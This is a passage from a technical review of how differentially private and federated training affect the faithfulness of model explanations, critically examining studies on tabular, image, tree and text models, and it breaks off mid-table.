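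| Adult | 84.6% | 73.7–76.1% | 75.9% |
| Credit | 75.1% | 37.9–69.3% | 77.9% |
| Compas | 75.8% | 63.3–65.7% | 63.5% |
| Hospital | 56.5% | 50.0–50.5% | 50.0% |

Neither the private models nor the non-private Credit model were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and the non-private Hospital model was only 6.5 points above chance. If a model ignores its input, the correct attribution is 0 for every feature, and removing features doesn't change its output. Accuracy alone can't establish that these models ignored their input, because their predicted probabilities could still vary. But comparing the faithfulness of a weak model with that of a model at chance can't show that private training doesn't make explanations less faithful.

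The training settings help explain the low accuracy. On Adult, the batch size was 5 and the noise multiplier at ε ≈ 5 was 14.7. The network had about 5,000 parameters, so by the earlier formula for DP-SGD, the noise in one step was at least 200 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. In the earlier example with groups of 600, the ratio was under 7. Larger batches might have produced a useful private model at the same ε, and measuring how private training affects faithfulness requires such a model.

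### Noise on explanations or on the model?

Gul and Homayounvala (2026), in *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, compared adding noise to finished explanations with adding noise to the model itself. They simulated three banks that jointly detect card fraud without sharing their records. Each bank trained 500 decision trees, and a central server combined them. The server explained predictions with TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for tree models. An attacker tried to tell from an explanation whether the transaction it explained had been in the training data.

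Their mechanism, DP-FedSHAP, clips each list of 40 SHAP scores to a Euclidean length of 0.8 and adds Laplace noise at a stated ε of 1.2. For comparison, they applied the same clipping norm and ε to the values stored in the trees' leaves, which the model adds up to make a prediction. The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model finds fraud. On this balanced dataset, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

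| System | Precision-recall area | Attack accuracy | Top-10 overlap | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model, no noise | 0.899 | 51.58% | 100% | 0.980 |
| Noise on explanations | 0.899 | 49.75% | 80% | 0.793 |
| Noise on leaf values | 0.504 | 49.92% | 70% | 0.762 |

Noise on the leaf values ruined the model. If the noise scale was the clipping length divided by ε, as the description suggests, it was 0.8/1.2 ≈ 0.67, which gives the noise on each leaf a standard deviation of 0.94. One bank's model makes a prediction by adding up one leaf value from each of 500 trees, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 21. On the log-odds scale that such models use, a value of 5 means a probability of 99%, so the noise determines almost every prediction.

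Gul and Homayounvala conclude that it is better to apply the privacy budget to the explanations. The comparison clearly supports this for usefulness, but the evidence on explanation quality and privacy is weaker.

An overlap of 80% is weak evidence that the explanations are still good, because the ruined model had an overlap of 70% even though it could no longer detect fraud. Both figures are far above the 25% expected by chance for ten features out of 40. The ruined model's trees still split on the same features as before, which probably preserved much of the ranking. The overlap also doesn't measure faithfulness in the sense used so far. It compares explanations of the noisy model with explanations of the original one, so TreeSHAP may describe the noisy model perfectly despite the 70% overlap.

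The 80% overlap can't describe typical individual explanations if the noise scale was 0.67. Across 40 features, noise of that scale has a length of about 6, while the clipped explanation has a length of at most 0.8. By the formula above, the correlation between a single noisy explanation and its clipped original would be at most about 0.13. Overlaps of exactly 80% and 70% suggest that the researchers compared one overall ranking of features before and after adding noise. Averaging over many transactions would remove much of the noise from such a ranking, so an auditor could still use it to learn which features matter to the model in general, but a customer who asks about one blocked payment would receive an explanation that is almost entirely noise.

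The attack results provide little evidence that the noise protects privacy. Combining the banks' models had already reduced the attacker's accuracy to 51.58%, from 61.67% for a centralised model. With 1,200 test explanations, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so 51.58% is not clearly different from guessing, and the further fall to 49.75% with the noise could be chance. The centralised model's explanations leaked far more, but the researchers didn't test the mechanism on them.

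The stated ε is also too low for this noise. Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of absolute changes, not the Euclidean length of the change. Two lists of Euclidean length 0.8 can lie 1.6 apart, and over 40 features the absolute changes can add up to 1.6 × √40 ≈ 10.1. With a noise scale of 0.67, the guarantee for swapping one explanation is then ε ≈ 15, not 1.2. Adding or removing a training record can change the model and therefore every explanation it produces, so the privacy loss for people in the training data grows with each explanation released. The stated aim of protecting everything a bank contributed would require even more noise. Gul and Homayounvala also derived the clipping threshold from the data, which would need its own privacy protection.

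Finally, the random number generator started from a fixed seed. This makes an experiment repeatable, but differential privacy requires noise that an attacker can't predict. Anyone who knows the seed and the code can regenerate the noise and subtract it, which recovers the clipped SHAP scores exactly. If a system restarted the generator from the same seed for each batch, the first explanation in every batch would get the same noise, and an attacker could cancel it without knowing the seed by subtracting one explanation from another. A deployed version would need secret, fresh randomness.

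Because the seed is fixed, the results also come from a single draw of noise. In earlier runs, which set the clipping threshold separately for training and test transactions, the attacker's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 52%. An attacker who is right 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question would be right 80% of the time by reversing every answer, so the low accuracy isn't evidence of privacy. Gul and Homayounvala attribute the instability to the separate thresholds and recommend averaging the attack's accuracy over several independent noise draws. The overlap and rank correlation also need to be averaged this way, since a single draw can't show how much of the difference between 80% and 70% is due to where the noise was placed.

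## What does private training do to explanations of image and time-series models?

Adding noise during training changes the model but not the explainer. A scattered heat map may therefore mean that the explainer failed, or that the private model really responds to scattered pixels, in which case the map is faithful.

In an early experiment, *When Differential Privacy Meets Interpretability* (Naidu, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2021) trained image classifiers with DP-SGD at ε from 0.5 to 10, on retinal photographs and on pictures of cats and dogs, and explained their predictions with Grad-CAM. It scored each heat map by multiplying the image by it, which dims everything outside the highlighted regions, and measuring how far the class score dropped. As with sufficiency, a smaller drop is better. For cats and dogs, the average drop was 2% without privacy, 6% at ε = 10 and 13% at ε = 0.5. But accuracy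 was also almost 25 percentage points lower at ε = 1 than at ε = 5, so much of the change may be due to weaker models.

### A comparison of 128 models

Saifullah and colleagues ran a much broader study, with six image datasets, five time-series datasets, seven network architectures and nine explainers. The images included faces, everyday objects, skin lesions and scanned documents. They trained models in four ways: with standard training, with DP-SGD or a similar private optimiser, with federated averaging, and with federated averaging plus private training. Federated averaging is a form of federated learning in which the server averages the parameters that the participants (clients) send. The study paired datasets and architectures in 32 combinations, which gives 128 models, one for each combination and training method.

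| Measure | Usual result for private training | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Ranked last almost everywhere | About level with normal training for InceptionTime, a time-series network |
| Infidelity | Ranked last overall | Image results varied by architecture |
| Ground-truth overlap | Ranked below normal and federated training | None, but only one synthetic dataset had a ground truth |
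| Max-sensitivity | Ranked last on time series and worse in half of the image comparisons | Both private methods ranked best for ConvNeXt, an image network, except on medical images |
| Continuity | Less smooth maps in every domain | Private federated training ranked best for EfficientNet on documents |

The heat maps also looked noisier. In one time-series dataset, a sharp peak marks each anomaly. The private model's attributions still highlighted the peak, but some also highlighted distant, unrelated points. In the synthetic images, the relevant shapes always lie near the centre, but private training spread the average heat map outwards.

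These results are ranks, which don't show the size of an effect. Four training methods with infidelities of 1.350, 1.351, 1.352 and 1.353 get the same ranks as four with infidelities of 1, 5, 20 and 80. Significance tests don't show the size either, because a tiny difference can be statistically significant if it is consistent. The tests also count the nine explainers' results for one model as separate observations, although one unlucky training run would affect all nine.

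Small differences are a particular concern for infidelity. Saifullah and colleagues rescaled every attribution map to a standard deviation of 1, and perturbed the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.003. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if they used the rescaled maps in the formula, the predicted change in output had a standard deviation of

0.003 × √150,528 ≈ 1.16.

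Such faint noise barely changes a real classifier's predicted probability, so the infidelity would be close to 1.16² ≈ 1.35 for almost any map of any model, and the ranking would depend on small deviations from that value. The rescaling does make the comparison fairer for continuity and max-sensitivity, because both depend on the scale of the scores.

AOPC has a different problem, which is that it depends on the model's starting confidence. If a ten-class model starts at a confidence of 0.95 and ends at 0.1 after the removals, its confidence falls by 0.85. A model that starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.1 falls by only 0.4, even if its attribution is just as good. Private training severely reduced accuracy on the four larger image datasets, even though the settings were tuned to keep it close to normal, so part of the lower AOPC may reflect lower confidence. An audit of intrusion-detection models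 also got opposite results.

The damage to continuity also depended on the explainer and the task. Occlusion and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from many partly masked inputs, lost much less smoothness than most gradient-based explainers. Integrated Gradients was among the worst affected on images. Saifullah and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that giving a whole patch one score averages out noise between its pixels. They add that private training often changed Occlusion maps substantially, so a smooth map is not necessarily faithful. Continuity fell more on tasks that depend on fine detail, such as classifying skin lesions, than on recognising objects or facial expressions.

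### Federated averaging

Federated averaging on its own stayed close to normal training on most measures and sometimes produced smoother attribution maps, but it has no DP guarantee without added noise.

Combining federated learning with private training reduced the loss in explanation quality. The combination gave better continuity than private training alone in most comparisons, and better overlap with the ground truth. This is likely because each client's noise is independent, so averaging the clients' parameters cancels some of it. The combination usually had lower accuracy than private training alone at a similar ε, so smoother explanations don't require a more accurate model. However, on two of the time-series datasets, the researchers had to raise ε to get usable models from the combination, so some of its advantage may come from weaker privacy.

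All the clients in that study had similar data. Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, varied how much the clients' data differed, without adding privacy noise. They trained a detector of faked face videos across five simulated clients and explained it with Grad-CAM. Lower values of the parameter α made the clients' data less alike. The last column gives the Jaccard index between the top 20% of pixels in each federated model's map and the top 20% in the centralised model's map.

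| Training | Accuracy | AOPC | Overlap with centralised map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 97.3% | 0.069 | – |
| Federated, α = 1 | 96.7% | 0.166 | 0.51 |
| Federated, α = 0.5 | 95.3% | 0.108 | 0.55 |
| Federated, α = 0.3 | 94.4% | 0.049 | 0.53 |
| Federated, α = 0.1 | 78.4% | −0.010 | 0.13 |

When the clients had similar data, AOPC was higher with federated training than with centralised training. Shahid and Mehboob suggest that averaging may remove quirks that a single training run would pick up. But they report only one model per setting. Their significance tests compare results across thousands of images, so the tests can show that these models differ, but not that a new centralised run would also score below a new federated one.

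At α = 0.1, the overlap of 0.13 was barely above the 0.11 expected from two random selections of 20% of the pixels. The negative AOPC may simply mean that the model had learned almost nothing, although Shahid and Mehboob take it as a sign that the maps mislead. Five out of six videos in the dataset are fake, so a model that calls everything fake would be about 83% accurate if the test images keep that proportion. The AOPC also varied much less between images than in the other settings, with a standard deviation of 0.06 instead of about 0.3. This suggests that masking hardly changed the output and that there were no decisive regions for an explainer to find.

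### Why might private training scatter the gradients?

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses how DP-SGD changes the features a small image network learns. It doesn't study attributions, but the network is simple enough that we can work out what the results imply for gradient saliency.

Each input x has two patches. One contains a feature that identifies the class, and the other contains random noise. The network has m filters for each class, and the score for a class is

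F(x) = (1/m) Σᵣ [max(0, wᵣ·x⁽¹⁾) + max(0, wᵣ·x⁽²⁾)],

where wᵣ is the list of weights in filter r. A filter is active on a patch if its weighted sum there is positive. The gradient of F with respect to a patch is therefore the sum of the active filters, divided by m. In this network, a saliency map directly displays the weights, so any noise in the weights appears in the map.

DP-SGD adds noise to every weight at every step, including the weights on pixels unrelated to the class. After T steps with learning rate η and noise of standard deviation σₙ per step, the accumulated noise in each weight has a standard deviation of ησₙ√T, unless later steps correct it. Training tends to correct noise that increases the error on the training data, but does much less to correct noise that is harmless there. Xu and Chen conclude that the network inevitably learns some noise unrelated to the class, and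 that its weights grow as training continues.

A linear model shows how this can damage the heat map more than the predictions. Suppose an image has 100 pixels. The 20 relevant pixels are all 1 for one class and all −1 for the other, while the remaining 80 are 1 or −1 at random. Training without noise gives the relevant pixels a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0. Now add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight.

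The relevant pixels still contribute 40 to the score on average, and the noise in all 100 weights adds up to a standard deviation of 10, because much of it cancels out. The model would misclassify about 3 images in 100,000. But a saliency map shows each weight separately, so the noise doesn't cancel, and private training makes the map noisier and less sparse. An irrelevant pixel now outranks a relevant one in about 14% of pairs, and the Gini index falls from 0.80 to about 0.44. The map is still faithful, with an infidelity of 0 both before and after private training, because the gradient of a linear model predicts its response exactly.

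In the theory, the damage also depends on how strong and how common a feature is. Xu and Chen derive an upper limit on the test error, in which the part due to privacy noise is proportional to

m / (Λ · γ · FNR).

FNR is the feature-to-noise ratio, the size of the feature divided by σₙ. γ is the share of training examples that contain the feature. Λ is a clipping factor:

Λ = C / (feature size + σₚ√d),

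where C is the clipping length, σₚ is the amount of noise in the data and d is the number of pixels in a patch. In their synthetic experiment, the strongest feature had a size of 4 and appeared in 44% of examples, while the weakest had a size of 0.5 and appeared in 11%. With d = 100 and σₚ = 0.2, the privacy term is about 13 times larger for the weak, rare feature. An upper limit doesn't have to match the actual error, but in the experiment the error was also larger for weaker features, and the gap widened as the noise increased. If saliency follows the weights, such features should be the first to disappear into the noise.

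Starting from a network pretrained on public data may help, because its filters begin without privacy noise. Xu and Chen show that this benefit shrinks as the features of the new data become less like those of the public data. When they rotated the images used for private fine-tuning and testing, one network's CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 91% with no rotation to 37% at 67.5 degrees. Deeper networks may behave differently, and their theory assumes the privacy noise is small compared with the features.

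### Do private and non-private models give the same explanations?

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, compared explanations of private and non-private models directly. They used 6,000 chest X-rays, divided equally between tuberculosis, pneumonia and normal cases, and three networks that had already learned from everyday photographs. They trained private versions at six values of ε from 0.4 to 10. For each test image on which the private and non-private models predicted the same class, they compared the two attributions as follows:

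1. Count the pixels whose scores have opposite signs, and exclude the attribution if they exceed 15%.
2. Compute the Kendall correlation between the remaining attributions, using only pixels with positive scores.

The average Kendall correlation never exceeded 0.32 for any disease class, network, explainer or ε. At 0.32, about 66% of pixel pairs are in the same order in the two maps, compared with 50% by chance.

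The sign check had already excluded two of the five explainers, Integrated Gradients and Grad-Shap, which averages gradients over several baselines. More than 45% of their pixel attributions changed sign, close to the 50% expected from random signs. Saliency could hardly fail the check because it drops the signs before the comparison, so its pass doesn't show that it is more reliable than Integrated Gradients.

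Manna and Sett report that the private models were almost as accurate as the non-private ones, except on normal X-rays at low ε. This would rule out lost accuracy as the main cause, but the accuracy result is hard to reconcile with their report that the two models agreed on more than half of the predictions in only about 70% of cases. The non-private models were right on at least 93% of images in every class, so a private model that agreed with one of them on at most half of a class could be right on at most about 57% of that class. Both results can hold only if the agreement figure is something other than the share of matching predictions, such as a chance-corrected score.

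#### Different is not the same as unfaithful

Manna and Sett assume that a private and a non-private model with the same architecture should have similar explanations for an image if they predict the same class for it. They adapt this from an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But the original assumption is about a model's predictions in general, and agreement on one image is much weaker evidence of shared reasoning.

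Even models that agree on all real data can have different, equally faithful attributions. If x₄ always equals x₁ in the data, as before, one model may learn 6x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ and another 3x₂ + x₃ + 6x₄. They make the same prediction for every real record, but at (1, 1, 1, 1) their attributions are (6, 3, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 6). Each list has an infidelity of 0 for its own model when features are removed one at a time. The Kendall correlation between the two lists is −0.67.

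Low agreement is a problem if someone wants to use the private model's explanations to audit the non-private model, as Manna and Sett intend. But a patient diagnosed by the private model needs to know what that model relied on, and how closely its explanation matches the non-private model's doesn't show whether the explanation is accurate. Manna and Sett didn't measure faithfulness because they distrusted the existing measures.

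They also report no comparison between non-private models retrained with different seeds, so the correlation of 0.32 could reflect privacy, ordinary variation between training runs, or both.

The private models also trained for longer, running for 50 epochs (passes through the data), while the non-private ones needed only 13 to 16 to exceed 95% accuracy. This difference is unlikely to fully explain the low correlation, because in a smaller test on CIFAR-10, both kinds of model trained for 50 epochs and the average correlation was still no higher than 0.3.

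#### Related layers, unrelated gradients

To look for a cause, Manna and Sett compared the networks layer by layer. They recorded each layer's activations, the values it passes on, for all the test images, then tested whether images that produced similar activations in the non-private network also tended to do so in the private one. This was true of at least 90% of layers, so the two networks had learned related representations.

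The representations were almost the same in the early layers and diverged in the later ones. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the first group of EfficientNet layers scored 0.94 at ε = 10 and the last group scored 0.44. At ε = 0.4, where the privacy noise is much stronger, the scores were 0.89 and 0.44. If noise caused most of the divergence in the last layers, their similarity should have been lower at ε = 0.4. It was the same, which suggests that the divergence came from something common to all the private runs, such as clipping or longer training, or from the variation that any retraining causes.

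Manna and Sett then ran the same test on gradients, which describe how the predicted class's score responds to small changes in each layer's activations. This time they found a relationship in at most 7% of layers, and a 5% significance threshold would produce about 5% by chance. They conclude that the two networks' gradients are independent, and that gradient-based explainers therefore can't produce comparable maps for both.

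But failing to detect a relationship doesn't prove independence. The test had at most 600 images to detect patterns among a very large number of values, so it could have missed a weak relationship. On CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, the test did detect a relationship for one of two networks, in all but the last two or three layers at ε = 4 and ε = 7. At ε = 10, with the least noise, it detected none in any layer. If privacy noise made the gradients independent, the relationship should be easiest to detect at ε = 10.

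Heat maps could also agree somewhat even if they were independent in this sense. If two networks always give high scores to the middle of an X-ray, their maps will be correlated on every image, even if the parts that vary between images are unrelated. A fixed pattern like this could explain some of the correlation of up to 0.32.

#### Noise on the heat maps instead

Manna and Sett therefore recommend keeping the non-private model and adding noise to its heat maps. They averaged each map over blocks of 14 × 14 pixels, added Laplace noise to the averages, and got useful results from ε = 4 upwards. The noisy maps had a mean structural similarity to the originals of 0.43 to 0.56, depending on the explainer and disease class. This measure compares brightness, contrast and local patterns, and is 1 for identical images. The physicians they consulted preferred Integrated Gradients and Grad-Shap,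 the two explainers that had failed the sign check.

These figures aren't comparable with the correlation of 0.32 because they come from a different measure, applied to two versions of one model's map instead of the maps of two models. Averaging over blocks also lowers the similarity before any noise is added.

The privacy guarantee is much weaker than ε = 4 suggests. The researchers set the noise to hide a change in at most 16 pixels of the heat map. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the most that such a change can add to the block averages is

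255 × 16 / 14² ≈ 20.8,

which gives a noise scale of 5.2 at ε = 4. But the heat maps of two patients can differ in every pixel, and a map of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. For swapping one patient's map for another's, the guarantee is only

ε = 4 × 50,176 / 16 ≈ 12,500.

The same problem affects people in the training data, whose records can influence every pixel.

The proposed system also discards noisy maps that have too little in common with the originals and sends the best one or two to a physician. Because this selection uses the original maps again, it doesn't count as post-processing and needs its own share of the privacy budget. The predictions come from a model without DP. Releasing only the predicted disease, without the probabilities, reduces what an attacker can learn but gives no privacy guarantee.

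### Hospitals with unusual data

*The Interplay Between Explainability and Differential Privacy in Federated Healthcare* (De Bosch, Protani and Taiello, 2026) studied private federated training for a different task, outlining brain tumours in three-dimensional scans. The federation had four clients, with data from BraTS, a standardised collection of brain scans, and from a European hospital whose scans were unlike the rest.

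Privacy noise reduced accuracy and explanation quality, disproportionately so where the data were unusual. The researchers call this the heterogeneity amplifier effect. It fits Xu and Chen's theory that noise most harms features shared by few training examples. Shahid and Mehboob found that differences between clients can also damage explanations without any privacy noise, so a test of the effect has to compare each hospital's private results with its own non-private results.

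According to CERN's summary of the study, Grad-CAM and Seg-Grad-CAM, its version for segmentation, often produced unusable explanations under strong differential privacy. One possible cause is that Grad-CAM keeps only the positive part of its weighted sum of feature maps. Suppose a region has values of 4 and 3 in two feature maps, with weights of 0.2 and −0.1. The sum is 0.5, so the region appears in the heat map. If training noise shifts the weights to 0.1 and −0.2, the sum becomes −0.2 and the region disappears. If this happens across the whole scan, the map is blank, even though the model may still respond to the tumour.

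The proposed remedy is BID-CAM (Boundary-Interior Disentangled CAM), which treats a tumour's boundary separately from its interior and accounts for the privacy noise. De Bosch and colleagues report that it preserved explanation quality better than the standard methods. According to CERN's summary, the advantage was greatest for hospitals with unusual data.

A method designed around boundaries and interiors could produce tumour-shaped maps even when the model has learned little. Replacing the model's weights with random ones and generating the maps again could test this. Shahid and Mehboob did this with their centralised video detector, and its Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, as they should. If BID-CAM still outlined the tumour after such a change, the outline would come from the method rather than the model.

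## What happens in models of tables and text?

A decision tree puts a record through a series of yes-or-no tests, called splits, until the record reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Trees have no gradients, so DP-SGD doesn't apply to them, and a designer has to add noise to the leaves or to the choice of splits. These two options have different effects. Gul and Homayounvala added noise to the leaves of their fraud model, which left the splits intact but ruined the predictions.

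### Noise in the choice of splits

Oliveira, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Federated Learning*, predicted household energy use from 19,735 records of temperature, humidity and other readings, with the training data divided among 20 simulated clients. Ordinary training picks the split with the largest gain, meaning the one that leaves the most similar records together. Their method, FEXT-DP, draws the split at random and gives each candidate a weight of

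exp(ε × gain / (2 × sensitivity)).

With a large ε, the mechanism nearly always selects the best split. If no gain exceeds the sensitivity, at ε = 0.01 the best split is at most exp(0.005) ≈ 1.005 times as likely to be selected as a useless one, so the tree is almost random. The paper doesn't state the sensitivity, so the actual amount of randomness is unknown.

The prediction error was only 1.18% higher than without privacy at ε = 0.01, and about the same at larger values of ε. Explanations based on SHAP scores changed less than those based on mean decrease in impurity, which adds up the gains from all of a feature's splits during training. By mean decrease in impurity, the humidity in one room was the most important feature in every model except the one with ε = 0.01, where the researchers report that importance spread over all features. With SHAP, some of the top features changed, and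 outdoor temperature dropped out of the main list for one prediction, but high and low values of each feature mostly pushed the prediction in the same direction as before.

Both results can hold because SHAP scores, unlike impurity scores, can be negative and so can cancel when averaged. Suppose energy use is 3x₁, and both x₁ and an irrelevant feature x₂ are 0 or 1 equally often. Random splitting makes two clients' trees split on x₂, and each tree fits a chance pattern in its own data. One learns 3x₁ + x₂ and the other 3x₁ − x₂. In each tree, x₂ accounts for 10% of the decrease in impurity, so its average share is also 10%. But the average of the two predictions is 3x₁, so x₂ has a SHAP score of 0. Useless splits can therefore raise a feature's impurity score even when their effects on the prediction cancel out. This cancellation would also explain why the error rose so little.

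But the evidence for either result is thin. Oliveira and colleagues compared the SHAP plots by eye and give no measure of correlation or overlap. They also report that the impurity scores were lower for all features at ε = 0.01, which is impossible if the scores cover every feature and add up to 100%. If the scores are raw totals, lower values mean that the splits reduced impurity less overall, and the importance may not have spread.

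The privacy guarantee is weaker than ε = 0.01 because the algorithm applies that ε to each split. Splits at the same depth use different records, so a tree of depth 10 has a total ε of 0.1, and 100 such trees trained on the same records have a total ε of 10. The published algorithm also adds no noise to the leaves. If a leaf stores the plain average of its records and contains only one, that average is the household's exact energy use.

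An older study, *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020), also found that the most relevant features were still recognisable when privacy changed their exact scores. It learns a probability distribution over feature weights and measures how far that distribution moves as privacy increases. At smaller ε, the distribution moved further from the non-private one, and the differences between features became less clear.

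### Rules from randomly built trees

A forest's splits use no privacy budget if their features and thresholds are drawn at random, without looking at the data. Only the class stored in each leaf then needs protection. In *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) extracted explanations from such forests of 10, 100 or 1,000 trees, using four tabular datasets and ε from 0.001 to 1.

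Their explanations are lists of conditions rather than scores. The method works as follows:

1. Keep the trees that voted for the forest's prediction.
2. Select the best of these by training accuracy, the length of the path to the leaf, and how many test records follow that path and get the right class.
3. Collect the conditions on the selected paths.
4. Merge conditions on the same feature. Within a tree, the strictest threshold stays, and across trees the loosest one does.

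Two measures are used to compare a private explanation with a non-private one. The first is the Jaccard index of the features in the two lists. The second is a new measure, the average threshold change, which is the average difference between the thresholds of features that appear in both lists, rescaled so that 0 is the smallest difference observed for a feature and 1 the largest.

| Measure | Result | Effect of more trees | Effect of ε |
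|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.39–0.87 with 10 trees, 0.88–1 with 1,000 | Higher | None observed |
| Average threshold change | 0.19–0.49 | Lower | None observed |
| Precision (how often matching records have the predicted class) | 66–82% with 10 trees and no privacy | Lower, down to 39% | Lower at ε = 0.001 and 0.01 |
| Coverage (share of records that match the list) | 1–15%, but 20–45% on Credit | Lower | None observed |
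| Length of the list | Longer for datasets with more features | Longer | None reported |

The researchers call the explanations faithful by design because every condition comes from the forest. The conditions do match the path a record takes, but some may not affect the prediction. Suppose a random tree first tests whether x₄ is above 0.5 and then, in both branches, tests x₁ and assigns the same classes. The rule for the input (1, 1, 1, 1) includes x₄ > 0.5, but SHAP would give x₄ a score of 0 because changing it never changes the result.

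The paper's example shows how this could mislead. A bank's model predicts that a customer, Carol, will repay, and the explanation is that she is female, has paid on time for three months and had a small bill two months ago. In a randomly built forest, the condition on sex may appear only because the program happened to draw that feature, but a reader would reasonably take it as evidence of discrimination.

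The random splits also explain why ε had no visible effect on consistency. The splits don't depend on the data, so ε can influence the list only through the leaves and the selection of trees. Two non-private forests with different seeds would also have different splits. Allana, Fletcher and colleagues don't report how much two such forests differ, so the differences they measured may come mostly from redrawing the trees.

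Larger forests are more consistent partly because their explanations include almost everything. If two lists each contain a random share p of the features, their expected Jaccard index is roughly p/(2 − p). The index is therefore about 0.39 for lists with 56% of the features and 0.89 for lists with 94%, even without any real agreement about which features matter. Thresholds converge for a similar reason. If n trees have random upper limits between a person's age and the maximum age, the loosest limit is on average n/(n + 1) of the way from that age to the maximum, which is 83% for 5 trees and 99% for 100. Two large forests therefore produce similar limits, which exclude almost nobody.

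On two of the datasets, there was also little for the attributions to explain. The non-private forests were 75–76% accurate on Adult and about 78% on Credit, which a model could match by always predicting the larger class. The private models in the 2025 study by Allana and colleagues had the same problem.

Selecting trees by their training accuracy uses the private records again, so the explanations aren't pure post-processing, although the researchers treat them that way.

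### An explainer trained with noise

FastSHAP avoids SHAP's many model evaluations by training a neural network, the explainer, to produce the scores in one step. It first trains a surrogate, another network that approximates the model's output when some features are missing. It then trains the explainer to minimise a quantity much like infidelity, using the surrogate in place of the model.

Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues, in *Differentially Private FastSHAP for Federated Learning Model Explainability*, adapted this to federated learning in a method called FastSHAP++. They trained all three networks with DP-SGD, using ε = 1 each for the model and the surrogate, and five values from 0.1 to 5 for the explainer. Basic composition gives a total ε of 2.1 to 7. The δ's also add up, reaching 0.003 on one dataset, which is high for clients with around a thousand records each.

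They compared the private explanations with those of a surrogate and explainer trained without noise. Both sets explain the same private model, so any difference can't be due to a change in the model. The table gives average results for three datasets, in the order Dutch (predicting income), ACSI (income in the United States) and ACSE (employment in the United States). In the last column, only the surrogate is private.

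| Measure | Better | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | No noise in explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Lower | 0.33 / 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.18 / 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.05 / 0.07 |
| Cosine similarity | Higher | 0.24 / 0.73 / 0.48 | 0.67 / 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.97 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.97 / 0.80 |
| Top-5 overlap | Higher | 0.44 / 0.66 / 0.41 | 0.60 / 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.80 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.82 / 0.69 |
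| Top-5 overlap with the same sign | Higher | 0.23 / 0.56 / 0.36 | 0.45 / 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.80 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.82 / 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation | Higher | 0.00 / 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.33 / 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.32 / 0.76 / 0.60 |
| Gap in faithfulness | Lower | 0.41 / 0.19 / 0.27 | 0.17 / 0.07 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.05 / 0.22 | 0.13 / 0.03 / 0.23 |

On Dutch at ε = 0.1, the private ranking matched the non-private one about as well as a random ranking would. The top-5 overlap was 0.44, or 0.23 when the signs also had to match, and with 12 features chance would give 0.42 and 0.21. Euclidean distance is a poor guide to such failures, since ACSE at ε = 0.1 had a smaller distance than Dutch at ε = 5 but also a lower rank correlation.

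Most of the improvement came between ε = 0.1 and ε = 1. Above ε = 1, removing the explainer's noise made little difference, so the remaining disagreement comes from the surrogate's noise or ordinary variation between training runs. On ACSE, the rank correlation peaked at 0.66 at ε = 1 and fell to 0.56 at ε = 5, although the researchers report that every measure improved as ε rose on every dataset.

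Another experiment in the paper shows roughly how much feature rankings vary without privacy noise. The explanations of a centralised and a federated FastSHAP explainer had rank correlations of 0.84 on Dutch, 0.70 on ACSI and 0.65 on ACSE. At ε = 1, the private explanations reached 0.69 on ACSI and 0.66 on ACSE, so on these two datasets noise changed the ranking about as much as a different way of training did. Noise changed the ranking much more on Dutch, where the correlation was 0.27 compared with 0.84 without noise. The researchers attribute the poor results on Dutch to the smaller amount of data per client.

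A gap of 0.41 is large for a measure that, like a correlation, runs from −1 to 1, although Bonsignori and colleagues describe the faithfulness results as very good. The gap also doesn't show which explanation is more faithful or how faithful either one is, so it would be 0 if both were equally unfaithful.

### Text rewritten for privacy

People who don't trust a service with their words can have a program rewrite them first, under local differential privacy. Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, tested three such programs:

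- TEM replaces each word with a random one, preferring words with similar meanings, at ε = 1, 2 or 3 per word.
- DP-Prompt has a language model paraphrase the text and draws each token (a word or part of a word) with controlled randomness, at ε = 118, 137 or 165 per token.
- DP-BART converts the whole text into a list of numbers, adds Gaussian noise and turns the result back into text, at ε = 500, 1,000 or 1,500 per text.

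The researchers stress that these values aren't comparable with each other, and most are very large. Under basic composition, a ten-word review rewritten by DP-Prompt at its strictest setting has a total ε of at least 1,180. TEM's guarantee also weakens as the words it hides become less alike. The results therefore describe the effects of rewriting but provide little evidence about explanations under strong formal privacy.

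The researchers rewrote three datasets: extracts from film reviews (SST-2, about 9 words each), news articles (AG News, 44 words) and customer reviews (Trustpilot, 60 words). They fine-tuned five language models on each version and explained the predictions with gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the usual way, by removing whole words, and with a softer version that removes only part of each word's internal representation.

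Their main result is a composite score,

CS(α) = α × F + (1 − α) × E,

where F is the classifier's rescaled F1 score, a measure of how well it predicts, E is the average of the four rescaled faithfulness measures, and α is ¼, ½ or ¾. The composite can rise when explanations get worse, provided that the predictions improve enough. But the published scores for two values of α are enough to separate the parts, because E = 2 × CS(¼) − CS(½). The table gives E, averaged over models and explainers, from the smallest ε to the largest.

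| Rewriting | AG News | SST-2 | Trustpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
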